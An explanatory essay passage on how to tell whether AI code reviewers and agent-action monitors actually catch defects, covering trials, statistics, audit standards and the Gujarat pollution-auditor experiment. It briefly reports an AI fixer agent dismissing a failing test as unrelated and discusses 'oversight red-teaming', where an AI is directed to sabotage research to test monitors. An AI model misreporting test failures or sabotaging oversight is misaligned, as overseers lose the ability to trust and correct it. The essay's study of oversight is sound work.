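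Speed doesn't help to identify a rubber stamp either, because a language model can read a thousand-line change in seconds, whereas a person who approves one within a minute can't have read it. The median wait for a first AI review was 4.7 minutes when a product reviewed its own code and 1.2 minutes when it reviewed another product's code. The gap mostly reflects which products did the reviewing, since Copilot is slower than most and dominates the first group.

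### Monitors of agents' actions

Everyday records are even less informative about monitors, because very few of an agent's many actions are harmful. Suppose an agent issues a million commands, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. A monitor that caught every harmful command would block about 5,100 commands (0.51%), and one that caught none would block about 5,000 (0.50%).

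The log gives a good estimate of the false rejection rate, because nearly everything the monitor stops is harmless. Even a low rate matters to users. At 0.5%, an agent that issues 200 commands in a session has a 63% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once, so developers have a strong incentive to make the monitor more lenient. The log would not show how many more harmful commands got through as a result.

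The developer has to measure the miss rate on a separate set of planted or past harmful actions, and such sets tend to be small. If a monitor misses five of 50 harmful actions, its measured miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%. A developer can therefore report a precise false rejection rate from ordinary traffic alongside a very rough miss rate. Because the two rates come from different material, combining them shows how well the monitor distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones only if the harmful actions in the test are typical of those it will meet.

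### Reading a reviewer's dashboard

Teams that use a commercial reviewer often see figures like these on a dashboard. Overrides, meaning merges that go ahead despite a rejection, are especially easy to misread. If people override 20 of 100 rejections, they may be correcting 20 false alarms or letting 20 defects through. The person who approved Vercel's high-risk change let a defect through, but at the time the approval would have looked like a sensible correction.

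Missing approvals are ambiguous too. According to Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs*, the commercial reviewer approves only pull requests that it rates as low-risk and free of bugs, and customers can restrict approval to certain pull requests. An unapproved pull request may contain a bug, carry too much risk or fall outside the customer's rules. A team that counts every missing approval as a block will overestimate how many faults the reviewer finds.

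| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | Everything the reviewer writes, sometimes including status notices | How many comments are correct, how many concern serious faults, and which defects the reviewer never mentioned |
| Comments acted on | Comments after which the author changed the code or marked the issue as addressed | Whether the change fixed a real defect, and whether the ignored comments were wrong or just unread |
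| Block rate | Items that the reviewer rejected or, in some systems, declined to approve | How many of those items were defective, how many defects got through, and whether a rule, a risk score or the model stopped each item |
| Overrides | Rejected items that people merged anyway | Whether the reviewer or the person was right |
| Reverts | Merged changes that someone later undid | Defects that nobody has noticed or that the team fixed another way, and how many reverts there would have been without the reviewer |

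## Trials of whether a review changes the outcome

Reverts show how many failures a team had with its reviewer in place. To find out what the reviewer contributed, the team also has to know what would have shipped without it, and that depends on every other check the code goes through.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 pull requests a month, 20 of them defective. The reviewer rejects 12 of the 20, along with 39 sound ones. Automated tests that run after the review would have stopped nine of the 12 anyway, and they also stop three of the eight defects the reviewer misses. If developers properly fix everything that either check rejects, five defects ship each month with the reviewer and eight would ship without it. A test with planted defects would correctly measure the catch rate as 60%, yet the reviewer keeps only three defects a month out of the product. If the tests could stop all 12, the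 reviewer would keep out none. It might still save time by finding faults earlier, but it would also hold up 39 sound changes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The team can count the five defects that shipped, but it can't count the three that would have shipped without the review. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe the same difficulty with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from defendants whom judges chose to release, not from a random sample.

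Outcome data are missing only for rejected cases, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, using the example of a microlending company he once advised. When the company's model predicted that a borrower would default but a loan officer had granted the loan, the repayment record showed whether the model was right. When the model favoured a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Similarly, a team can check a new reviewer's objections to code that shipped, but it has no production record for code that its existing process rejected.

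Code is easier to study than loans in one respect, because the team can run its later tests on the rejected versions without shipping them. Doing so shows that the tests would have stopped nine of the 12, but not whether a colleague would have noticed the other three or whether those bugs would have caused trouble.

Statistical adjustment can't reliably estimate what rejected items would have done. The usual methods assume that every item had some chance of getting through, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, because people always reject the cases they find obvious. If a reviewer rejects every change to the login code, data on other changes can't show what the rejected ones would have done. A trial avoids the problem by deciding some cases at random or by withholding the reviewer's verdicts.

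### Running the reviewer silently

In a silent trial, the reviewer judges every item but nobody sees its verdicts, and the existing process continues. The team waits for defects to surface and then checks which of them the reviewer had rejected. In the example, eight defects a month would ship, and the reviewer would have rejected three of them. After five months, 40 defects would have shipped, including 15 that the reviewer had rejected. The team would therefore estimate that the reviewer would have stopped 38% of the shipped defects, with a 95% interval from 23% to 54%.

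Silencing the reviewer adds no risk if it is new, but removes a working check if the team already relies on it. The trial also assumes that defects surface and that developers would have acted on the rejections.

Silent trials are common in medicine, and they can show that a model worked only on old data. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. The patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of patients.

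When faults are rare, silent running mostly tests for false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that watched a working AI agent for fabricated output. On its first day, it raised an alarm over star ratings that were supposed to repeat. After its developers fixed the rule, it raised no alarms for 26 days, but a monitor that missed every fabrication could have had the same result.

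A silent trial also can't show how people would respond to the verdicts. A colleague who knows that an AI has approved a change may read it less carefully, and the AI would then contribute less than the silent trial suggests. If the AI is to replace the colleague, selective labels are a problem again, because no one sees how the changes that colleagues rejected would have turned out. Suppose colleagues reject 100 of 1,000 pull requests and the AI would approve 40 of those. Without further evidence on the 40, the number of defective pull requests that the AI would let through is uncertain by up to 40. D'Amour gives the general form of this bound, which widens with the share of items that people reject and the AI would approve.

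### Leaving out the review at random

The most direct trial is to give each pull request a 50% chance of skipping the AI review. Both groups go through all the other checks, and the team compares how many defects ship in each. Random assignment avoids RADAR's problem of reviewing changes that were already unlikely to fail. The comparison also captures every way the review can affect the outcome, including through comments that authors act on and colleagues who become less careful because of it.

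The drawback is the sample size. If a share p₁ of unreviewed changes and p₂ of reviewed ones ship a defect, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

changes in each group. In the example, p₁ is 0.8% and p₂ is 0.5%, so n is about 11,300. The trial would take nearly two years, and the unreviewed group would ship about 34 defects that the reviewer would have kept out. If defects were ten times as common (8% against 5%), about 1,060 changes in each group would be enough.

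When a person must make the final decision, the team can instead randomise whether that person sees the AI's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) develops this design for settings such as bail, where the law may not let an AI decide. The trial can measure how much the recommendation improves people's decisions, but can only put bounds on how well the AI would do alone.

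Trials in live code review are feasible, and they need far fewer code changes to detect an effect on outcomes such as review time than on rare defects. For five weeks in late 2024, Meta randomly varied whether an AI proposed patches in response to review comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that human reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at diffs when the patches were shown, a delay that a silent trial would not have revealed. Showing the patches only to authors, and collapsing them for reviewers, removed the delay.

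### Releasing some of the rejected items

An omission trial wastes most of its sample, because the reviewer would have approved about 95% of the changes anyway, and skipping the review makes little difference to those. A team can learn more from each change by reviewing everything and letting a random share of the rejected changes proceed as if approved.

The payments company Stripe used this method to test a model that blocks fraudulent charges. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* gives an invented example with a million charges, of which the model blocks 100,000. Stripe lets 5% of those through at random, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released charge stands for 20 blocked ones, so about 80,000 of the blocked charges must have been fraudulent. The model also approved 10,000 fraudulent charges, so it caught 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. The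 other 1,000 released charges were legitimate, so the model wrongly blocked about 20,000, a false rejection rate of 2.2%.

The chance of release can vary from charge to charge. Manapat recommends releasing more charges with scores near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none that look like obvious fraud. A released charge that had a one-in-five chance of release then counts as five charges, and one that had a one-in-a-hundred chance counts as a hundred. The company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it knowingly lets through, with a larger budget narrowing the error bars.

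In the software example, the reviewer rejects 51 pull requests a month. If the team releases a fifth of them, it will have released about 100 after ten months, and about six will have shipped a defect. That implies the reviewer keeps out three defects a month, with a 95% interval from about one to six. The omission trial would let 34 defects ship and take about twice as long. But releasing rejected changes measures only the effect of rejections, not of comments on approved changes. The team also has to hide the reviewer's objections from whoever wrote the released changes, since they might otherwise fix the faults.

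A team would be reckless to release rejected changes to its payment code. If it releases only low-stakes rejected changes, such as those to an internal dashboard, the result applies only to changes like those.

Some rejected code passes when authors resubmit it unchanged. When Farrag had reviewers judge the same programs twice, 28 of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct became approvals the second time. Code that passes on a retry tends to be code the reviewer was unsure about, so it doesn't represent everything the reviewer rejects, and letting authors resubmit code until it passes can't replace a trial.

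### Stricter and more lenient reviewers

Economists have long used differences in leniency between officials to study the effects of decisions that nobody could ethically randomise. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the method with two patent examiners, one tough and one lenient, who are assigned applications by coin toss. The two groups of applications are alike on average, so if the lenient examiner's applicants later invent more, the additional patents must be the reason. Dividing the difference in later inventions by the difference in approval rates gives the effect of one patent.

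A team could do the same with two AI reviewers. Suppose that for every 1,000 changes, the lenient one rejects 20 and lets six defects ship, while the strict one rejects 51 and lets five ship. The 31 extra rejections prevent one defect, so about 3% of them are worthwhile. Every change still gets a review, so this trial is easier to defend than one that skips reviews. But it can't show whether rejecting the changes that both reviewers would reject prevents defects, and reliably detecting a difference of one defect per 1,000 would take about 86,000 changes in each group.

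The calculation also assumes that the reviewer affects the outcome only through its verdict. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if patent examiners also gave firms advice. AI reviewers routinely give advice, and a stricter model may also write more useful comments. A team can avoid the problem by keeping the model and its comments the same and using two different pass marks.

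Unlike a judge or patent examiner, that model can score every change, so the team knows exactly which ones fall between the two pass marks. The team can then compare outcomes for only those changes. This amounts to releasing changes near the threshold at random, and it needs a much smaller sample. Random assignment is more useful when the reviewers are people, because nobody can replay their decisions under a different standard.

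### Reviewing a draft and then repairing it

Benchmarks make trials easier because skipping a review doesn't harm any customers. Researchers can grade the same draft before and after the review, so each task serves as its own control.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a review changes the outcome on 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's without running the code. The reviewer returned a final program, which could be the unchanged draft.

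| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse, partly because Claude's drafts contained only ten failures to repair. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude, which spent more than twice as long on each draft, had already found most of the errors a reviewer could find by reading. The prompt may have added to the damage, since it required a complete program every time, which gave the reviewer a chance to rewrite working code.

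In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue describes testing three separate agents on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. One agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and a third dealt with the comments. The review and repair did not significantly change the mean score, which was based on how many hidden tests the code passed. Imbue ran the writing agent on 175 Python tasks but used subsets of them for its experiments, and it doesn't state how many tasks went into this comparison, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

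The score stayed the same in more than 70% of trials, rose in some and fell in others. In one task, a change to the automation tool Ansible passed 22 of 23 tests. The reviewer pointed out two problems, and all four versions of the fixer then produced code that passed all 23. In another, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colours, and the reviewer asked for more tests. The fixer, a weaker Claude Sonnet model, added them but also rewrote the rounding. When an existing test then failed, the fixer dismissed the failure as unrelated.

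To test how often review breaks working code, Imbue took 15 tasks on which the original code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight, asking for more tests in six and pointing out possible errors in the code in two. After the fixer addressed these issues, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the breakage rate runs from 0.2% to 32%.

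If any comment counted as a rejection, the reviewer would have rejected 53% of these working solutions. That isn't a proper false rejection rate, because code can pass its tests and still be poor. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed a related benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. Imbue also found improvements that the tests didn't measure, such as a fix that stopped a program from repeating its set-up.

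The damage depended on which model made the fixes and on its instructions. Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when given full review comments and 19 when given only summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9 lines respectively. Telling the fixer to address an issue only when it was confident eliminated Sonnet's worst failures. A gate that blocks work until an agent has dealt with every comment would prevent it from skipping issues it was unsure about, so even a correct objection could leave the code worse than before.

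*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) found that review neither repaired nor broke any solution. Agents from different companies reviewed and revised solutions to 12 GitHub issues. Of 40 completed runs, the same four passed the hidden tests before and after the review. If the 36 failed runs were independent, the true repair rate would probably be below 8%, but with only 12 different issues, a rate of 20% would still be plausible. The paper warns that the result doesn't show that AI review is useless.

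### Feedback to referees at ICLR 2025

The 2025 ICLR conference tested an AI that could advise referees but not block anything. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. It read human referees' reviews and privately asked them to make vague criticisms specific, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Referees could ignore the feedback, and it played no part in decisions about papers.

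The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the others needed none, according to the system. Referees revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison leaves out selected reviews that were already good, which could bias it. But even if referees revised none of those, they revised 22.4% of all selected reviews, 13 percentage points more than in the control group, so the feedback clearly changed what referees wrote.

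The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% interval roughly −0.3 to 3.3 points). About a third of the papers were in the second group. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.5 points would take about 15,000 papers in each group, more than the whole conference received. Decisions could also improve without changing the acceptance rate, if the feedback led the conference to reject more flawed papers and accept equally many more sound ones.

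In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar consider this result consistent with the system's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers. The system helped referees express objections they already had and was not designed to add new ones. The trial shows that advice can change many reviews without measurably changing decisions, but it is weak evidence about a reviewer that reports faults nobody else has noticed.

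## Why organisations tolerate checks that only approve

A team can keep an automated reviewer for years without testing whether it ever blocks anything, partly because false rejections cause trouble sooner than missed defects. When the reviewer wrongly rejects a change, the author has to read the objection, then argue with it or rework code that was fine, and a release may slip by a day. A missed defect may not surface until months later, when the author has moved to another team, and much of the harm may fall on customers or on-call engineers. The people delayed by rejections therefore have a reason to want fewer of them, while the people who would benefit from more are usually not there to ask for them.

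### When blocking pays

Let p be the probability that an item is defective, given everything known about it, including the reviewer's verdict. Let R be the cost of rejecting a sound item, and M the extra cost of dealing with a defect after release instead of now. Rejecting the item costs (1 − p)·R on average, because it does harm only if the item is sound. Approving it costs p·M. Blocking is cheaper when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·R, which rearranges to

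p > R / (R + M)

If missing a defect and rejecting a sound item are equally harmful, blocking is worthwhile only when the item is more likely than not to be defective. If missing a defect is 99 times as harmful, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect is above 1%.

The threshold depends on whose costs go into M. Suppose a false rejection costs a team $200 in time and delay. A missed defect costs the team $600 to repair later, and costs customers and other teams another $9,400. Counting only the team's costs, the threshold is 200/800, or 25%. Counting everyone's, it is 200/10,200, or about 2%. Blocking a change that has a 10% chance of being defective is therefore worthwhile overall but not for the team.

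Many real rejections could cost a team more than they save it, yet still be worthwhile for everyone together. For example, a reviewer might catch 55% of defective changes and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. Given 2,000 changes, 20 of them defective, it would reject 11 defective changes and 99 sound ones, so a rejected change would have a 10% chance of being defective. Those rejections would save the team $6,600 and cost it $19,800. For everyone together, they would save $110,000 at the same cost. A manager who sees only the team's budget would sensibly make the reviewer's rejections advisory, even though the reviewer works.

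The team's threshold rises further if the team doesn't have to repair every defect itself. If other people repair half of them, M falls to $300 and the threshold becomes 40%.

The rule can also justify ignoring a reviewer. If the reviewer's discrimination is zero, a rejection leaves the chance of a defect at 1%, below even the 2% threshold. A team that overrides every rejection may therefore be right, but it can't know until it measures the reviewer's discrimination.

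### Pressure on the people who review

Most software organisations don't seem to keep the figures they would need to include missed defects in this calculation. In November 2026 LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, released a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the United States and Europe, 325 completed it. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports that 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, 30% said theirs track how many tokens their AI tools use, and 24% said theirs track nothing about code review.

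Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, so the review may miss the same errors that were missed when the code was written. Only 14% had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% applied their guidelines inconsistently, and 42% let each team decide how to review it.

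In the same survey, 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 14% named the person who approved the change. Approvers who expect someone else to be held accountable for a defect risk little by approving.

These results suit the sponsor, which sells a reviewer that is separate from the agent that wrote the code. They are also self-reported. Organisations that rely on an agent's review may also rely on human review, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Those manual reviews may be shallow, as 58% said they understand what a change is meant to do but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

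Sources disagree on whether the pressure has led teams to approve more code unread. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani finds this figure the hardest to dismiss because nobody decided to stop reviewing; reviewers just fell behind. He also warns that Faros sells to this market.

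*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of agents' merged pull requests in public GitHub projects had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for code written by people. However, in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for pull requests by people. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

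A study of 718 firms by Fiona Chen and James Stratton suggests that human reviewers haven't simply become more lenient. Requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled after coding agents arrived, although pull requests didn't get larger, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of their paper. Worse drafts could explain the rise, as could stricter approval rules that some firms introduced after outages.

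Buying an AI reviewer may not relieve the pressure. *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), another AI-generated summary from Pipeline Mag, describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. They said AI review made their own reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't. Heavier users may already have had more to review. Still, developers can like an AI reviewer and want to keep it without any evidence of what it blocks.

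### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest field evidence on checks that only approve comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

From 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which was supposed to measure pollutants in three seasons. The factory hired and paid the firm, so a firm that reported violations risked losing the client, and one known for leniency could win more clients. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

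The experiment randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew these back-checks could happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

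Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. If reporting a reading above the limit counts as a rejection, the auditors' block rate was 7% and the defect rate was 59%, so they caught at most 12% of the violations. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

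The next table applies the same calculation to all the pollutants together, using readings from the end of the second year.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33% |
| Highest possible catch rate | 35% | 86% |

Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest audit and a back-check of the same plant can disagree. But chance would put the auditors' readings above the back-checks as often as below them. The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80% under the new rules.

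Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was under the new rules, so its leniency under the old rules didn't come from a lack of skill.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of that difference, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. The improvement was clearest in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern may be because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant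 exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed what plants did only when the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. Neither a plant nor its auditor would have counted most of those benefits when they agreed on a lenient report.

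### What carries over to AI reviewers

An engineering team that chooses its own AI reviewer is much like a factory that hires its own auditor. The team picks the vendor, writes the instructions, decides how serious a finding must be to block a change, and can cancel the subscription if the tool holds up too much work. This gives vendors a commercial reason to make their reviewers lenient. An organisation can weaken that incentive by having someone who isn't responsible for the team's deadlines choose the reviewer and control its settings and budget.

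Back-checks can be used on an AI reviewer almost unchanged, as blind audits of the items it approved. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks never audited the same plants themselves. A second run of the reviewing model would be less independent than those colleges were.

Paying for accuracy doesn't work directly on a language model, because the model earns no fee. A model with fixed weights also won't become more careful because someone might check its work later, unless its instructions or training make it respond to that possibility. The incentive has to apply to the people who train, sell and configure the reviewer, or to the people who submit work to it. CodeRabbit does something like this with its own engineers. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most low-risk changes there ship without human review, but that the company tracks the defects each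 engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review have to send their work to a human reviewer until their record improves, so they bear some of the consequences of defects they could have prevented.

A more important difference is that the Gujarat auditors could measure pollution accurately when the rules gave them a reason to, while a model that approves a flawed proof may be unable to find the flaw. Changing who pays for the model would not give it that ability, but better incentives could still lead an organisation to discover the problem and replace the model.

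### Controls that have never fired

The old Gujarat scheme looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Financial auditors have terms for the difference between written rules and practice.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a listed company's financial controls, separates a control's design from its operating effectiveness. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people carry it out as prescribed. The control operates effectively if it works as designed and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. For an AI reviewer, the design includes its instructions, the material it can read and the merge rule that makes its rejections binding. A team can check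 these in the settings, but it needs evidence from actual use to judge whether the reviewer operates effectively.

The standard ranks evidence about whether a control works from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching the control at work, inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. Even if auditors find no errors in the accounts, they can't infer from this that a control works and must test it directly. They need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works.

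Some controls never operate because nothing happens that requires them. Technology companies often commission a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's examination of the controls that protect customers' data. A Type 1 report covers only whether the controls are suitably designed, as in METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. In a Type 2 report on the software company minware (2025), management stated that the controls for one criterion "did not operate" in the year to September 2025 because the circumstances that called for them never arose.

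Strike Graph's *Attestation of Non-Occurrence*, a help page from a compliance vendor, explains how auditors handle procedures that were never used. If a company has dismissed nobody, the auditor may report that the dismissal procedure could not be tested. This doesn't count as a failure, but it isn't evidence that the procedure works, because the company has only attested that no dismissals occurred.

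An AI reviewer that has never rejected anything doesn't fit this exemption well. Unlike personnel records, which can show that nobody left, a log of approvals can't show that nobody submitted a defective change. The reviewer has also operated on every change, so an auditor has many decisions to examine. If an audit finds no defects among the approved changes, planting one gives the reviewer something it should reject. Strike Graph mentions that a company may have rehearsed its response to a data breach before one happens, and a planted defect is a similar rehearsal.

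Software that monitors compliance can make the problem harder to see. The accounting firm KPMG, which has an interest in selling human judgement, warned in 2026 that automated compliance platforms may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it works. A green tick for "code review enabled" would be an example.

### Audits of AI developers

Outside audits of AI developers can also check how a process is designed without checking whether it works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) surveys the existing schemes. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard to which both Anthropic and OpenAI are certified, has auditors check whether management processes exist. US banking regulators have mature guidance on managing the risks of models in use, but their 2026 revision leaves out generative and agentic AI. A proposal by Brundage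 and colleagues goes further, giving auditors months of access and the authority to interview staff about how processes work in practice.

Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", the closest proposal to a direct test of whether oversight works. A developer would direct an AI system to subvert its research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and see whether the oversight systems it uses in production catch the attempt. This would test a monitor in the same way that a planted defect tests a reviewer. Under this proposal, though, developers would be testing their own oversight systems.

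These standards and proposals don't settle what auditors will be legally required to test. A monitor that reads every action and never raises an alarm could pass if auditors only have to check whether the developer follows its written safety framework, but it would fail if they had to measure how much planted sabotage it catches.

### The case for rarely blocking

A reviewer that seldom blocks may still be doing what a well-run organisation wants. Suppose only 0.1% of changes are defective, and the reviewer catches 55% of those but also wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes. A rejection then has a 1.1% chance of being right. That is below the 2% threshold, so ignoring the rejection is correct even after counting everyone's costs.

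Easy rollback has a similar effect because it lowers M. Suppose a team releases each change to a few users first, notices a failure within minutes and reverses it, so that a missed defect costs everyone a total of $300. The threshold becomes 40%, and most rejections by this reviewer would not justify a delay. But rollback helps only if the harm is reversible and, as with counts of reverts, someone notices the failure. Reversing a change doesn't recover leaked passwords or deleted data. Gill advises sending changes to payments, authorisation rules, databases and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Osmani would also consider how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it, so a prototype with no users might reasonably get almost no review.

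Alarm fatigue sets in when people get so many false alarms that they start to ignore the real ones. A stricter reviewer can then stop fewer defects than a lenient one. Among 2,000 changes with 20 defects, the reviewer in the example makes 110 rejections, 11 of them right. If developers read only 40% of its objections and override the rest, it stops about four defects. A more lenient reviewer that made 58 rejections, eight of them right, would stop about six if developers read 80% of its objections. Alarm fatigue is a particular danger with AI code reviewers, because some of them reject a large share of sound code.

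Review can also be worthwhile when it blocks nothing. Agarwal and colleagues list transferring knowledge, introducing new team members and keeping the team aware of changes among its established purposes. A senior engineer who approves everything a trusted colleague writes still learns how the system is changing. This defence is weaker for AI reviewers, because no one on the team learns anything when an AI approves a change that nobody reads. An AI that explains the change to a human reviewer might help.

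### Telling a choice from neglect

A team that has chosen to block rarely should be able to show its estimate of M and say whose losses it includes. If the team counted only its own repair time, the support staff and customers who deal with the failures could correct the estimate. To support a claim that few defects reach the reviewer, the team needs a blind audit of approvals and a test with planted defects.

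If a team defends a check that only approves by saying that bad changes are easy to roll back, it can list its past failures and record how long each took to notice and reverse, and what the reversal could not undo. It can also put a harmless fault into a staged release and see whether its monitoring raises the alarm.

If alarm fatigue is the problem, developers should read and act on a larger share of the remaining rejections after a team loosens the reviewer's threshold. If they ignore 58 objections as readily as they ignored 110, the change has only let more defects through. The team also needs to check some of the overrides, since a developer who rarely overrides the reviewer might be paying more attention or just accepting every rejection.

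The knowledge-sharing defence is harder to test, but Bodkin and colleagues propose a method for AI research labs. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. An ordinary team could do a milder version by asking whoever approved a change last week to explain what it does. If reviewers can't answer, they aren't blocking defects or spreading knowledge.

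It also matters whether anyone made the decision. A deliberate policy has an owner, a date and a result that would make the owner change it, such as a catch rate below 50% on payment bugs planted as a test. If Osmani is right that nobody decided to allow the rise in unreviewed merges that Faros recorded, it had none of these.

Organisations don't always fix a check they know is failing. Before the Gujarat experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. The regulator gave most of the reports only a formal reading. The factories went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't following them up, but they lost and the audits continued.
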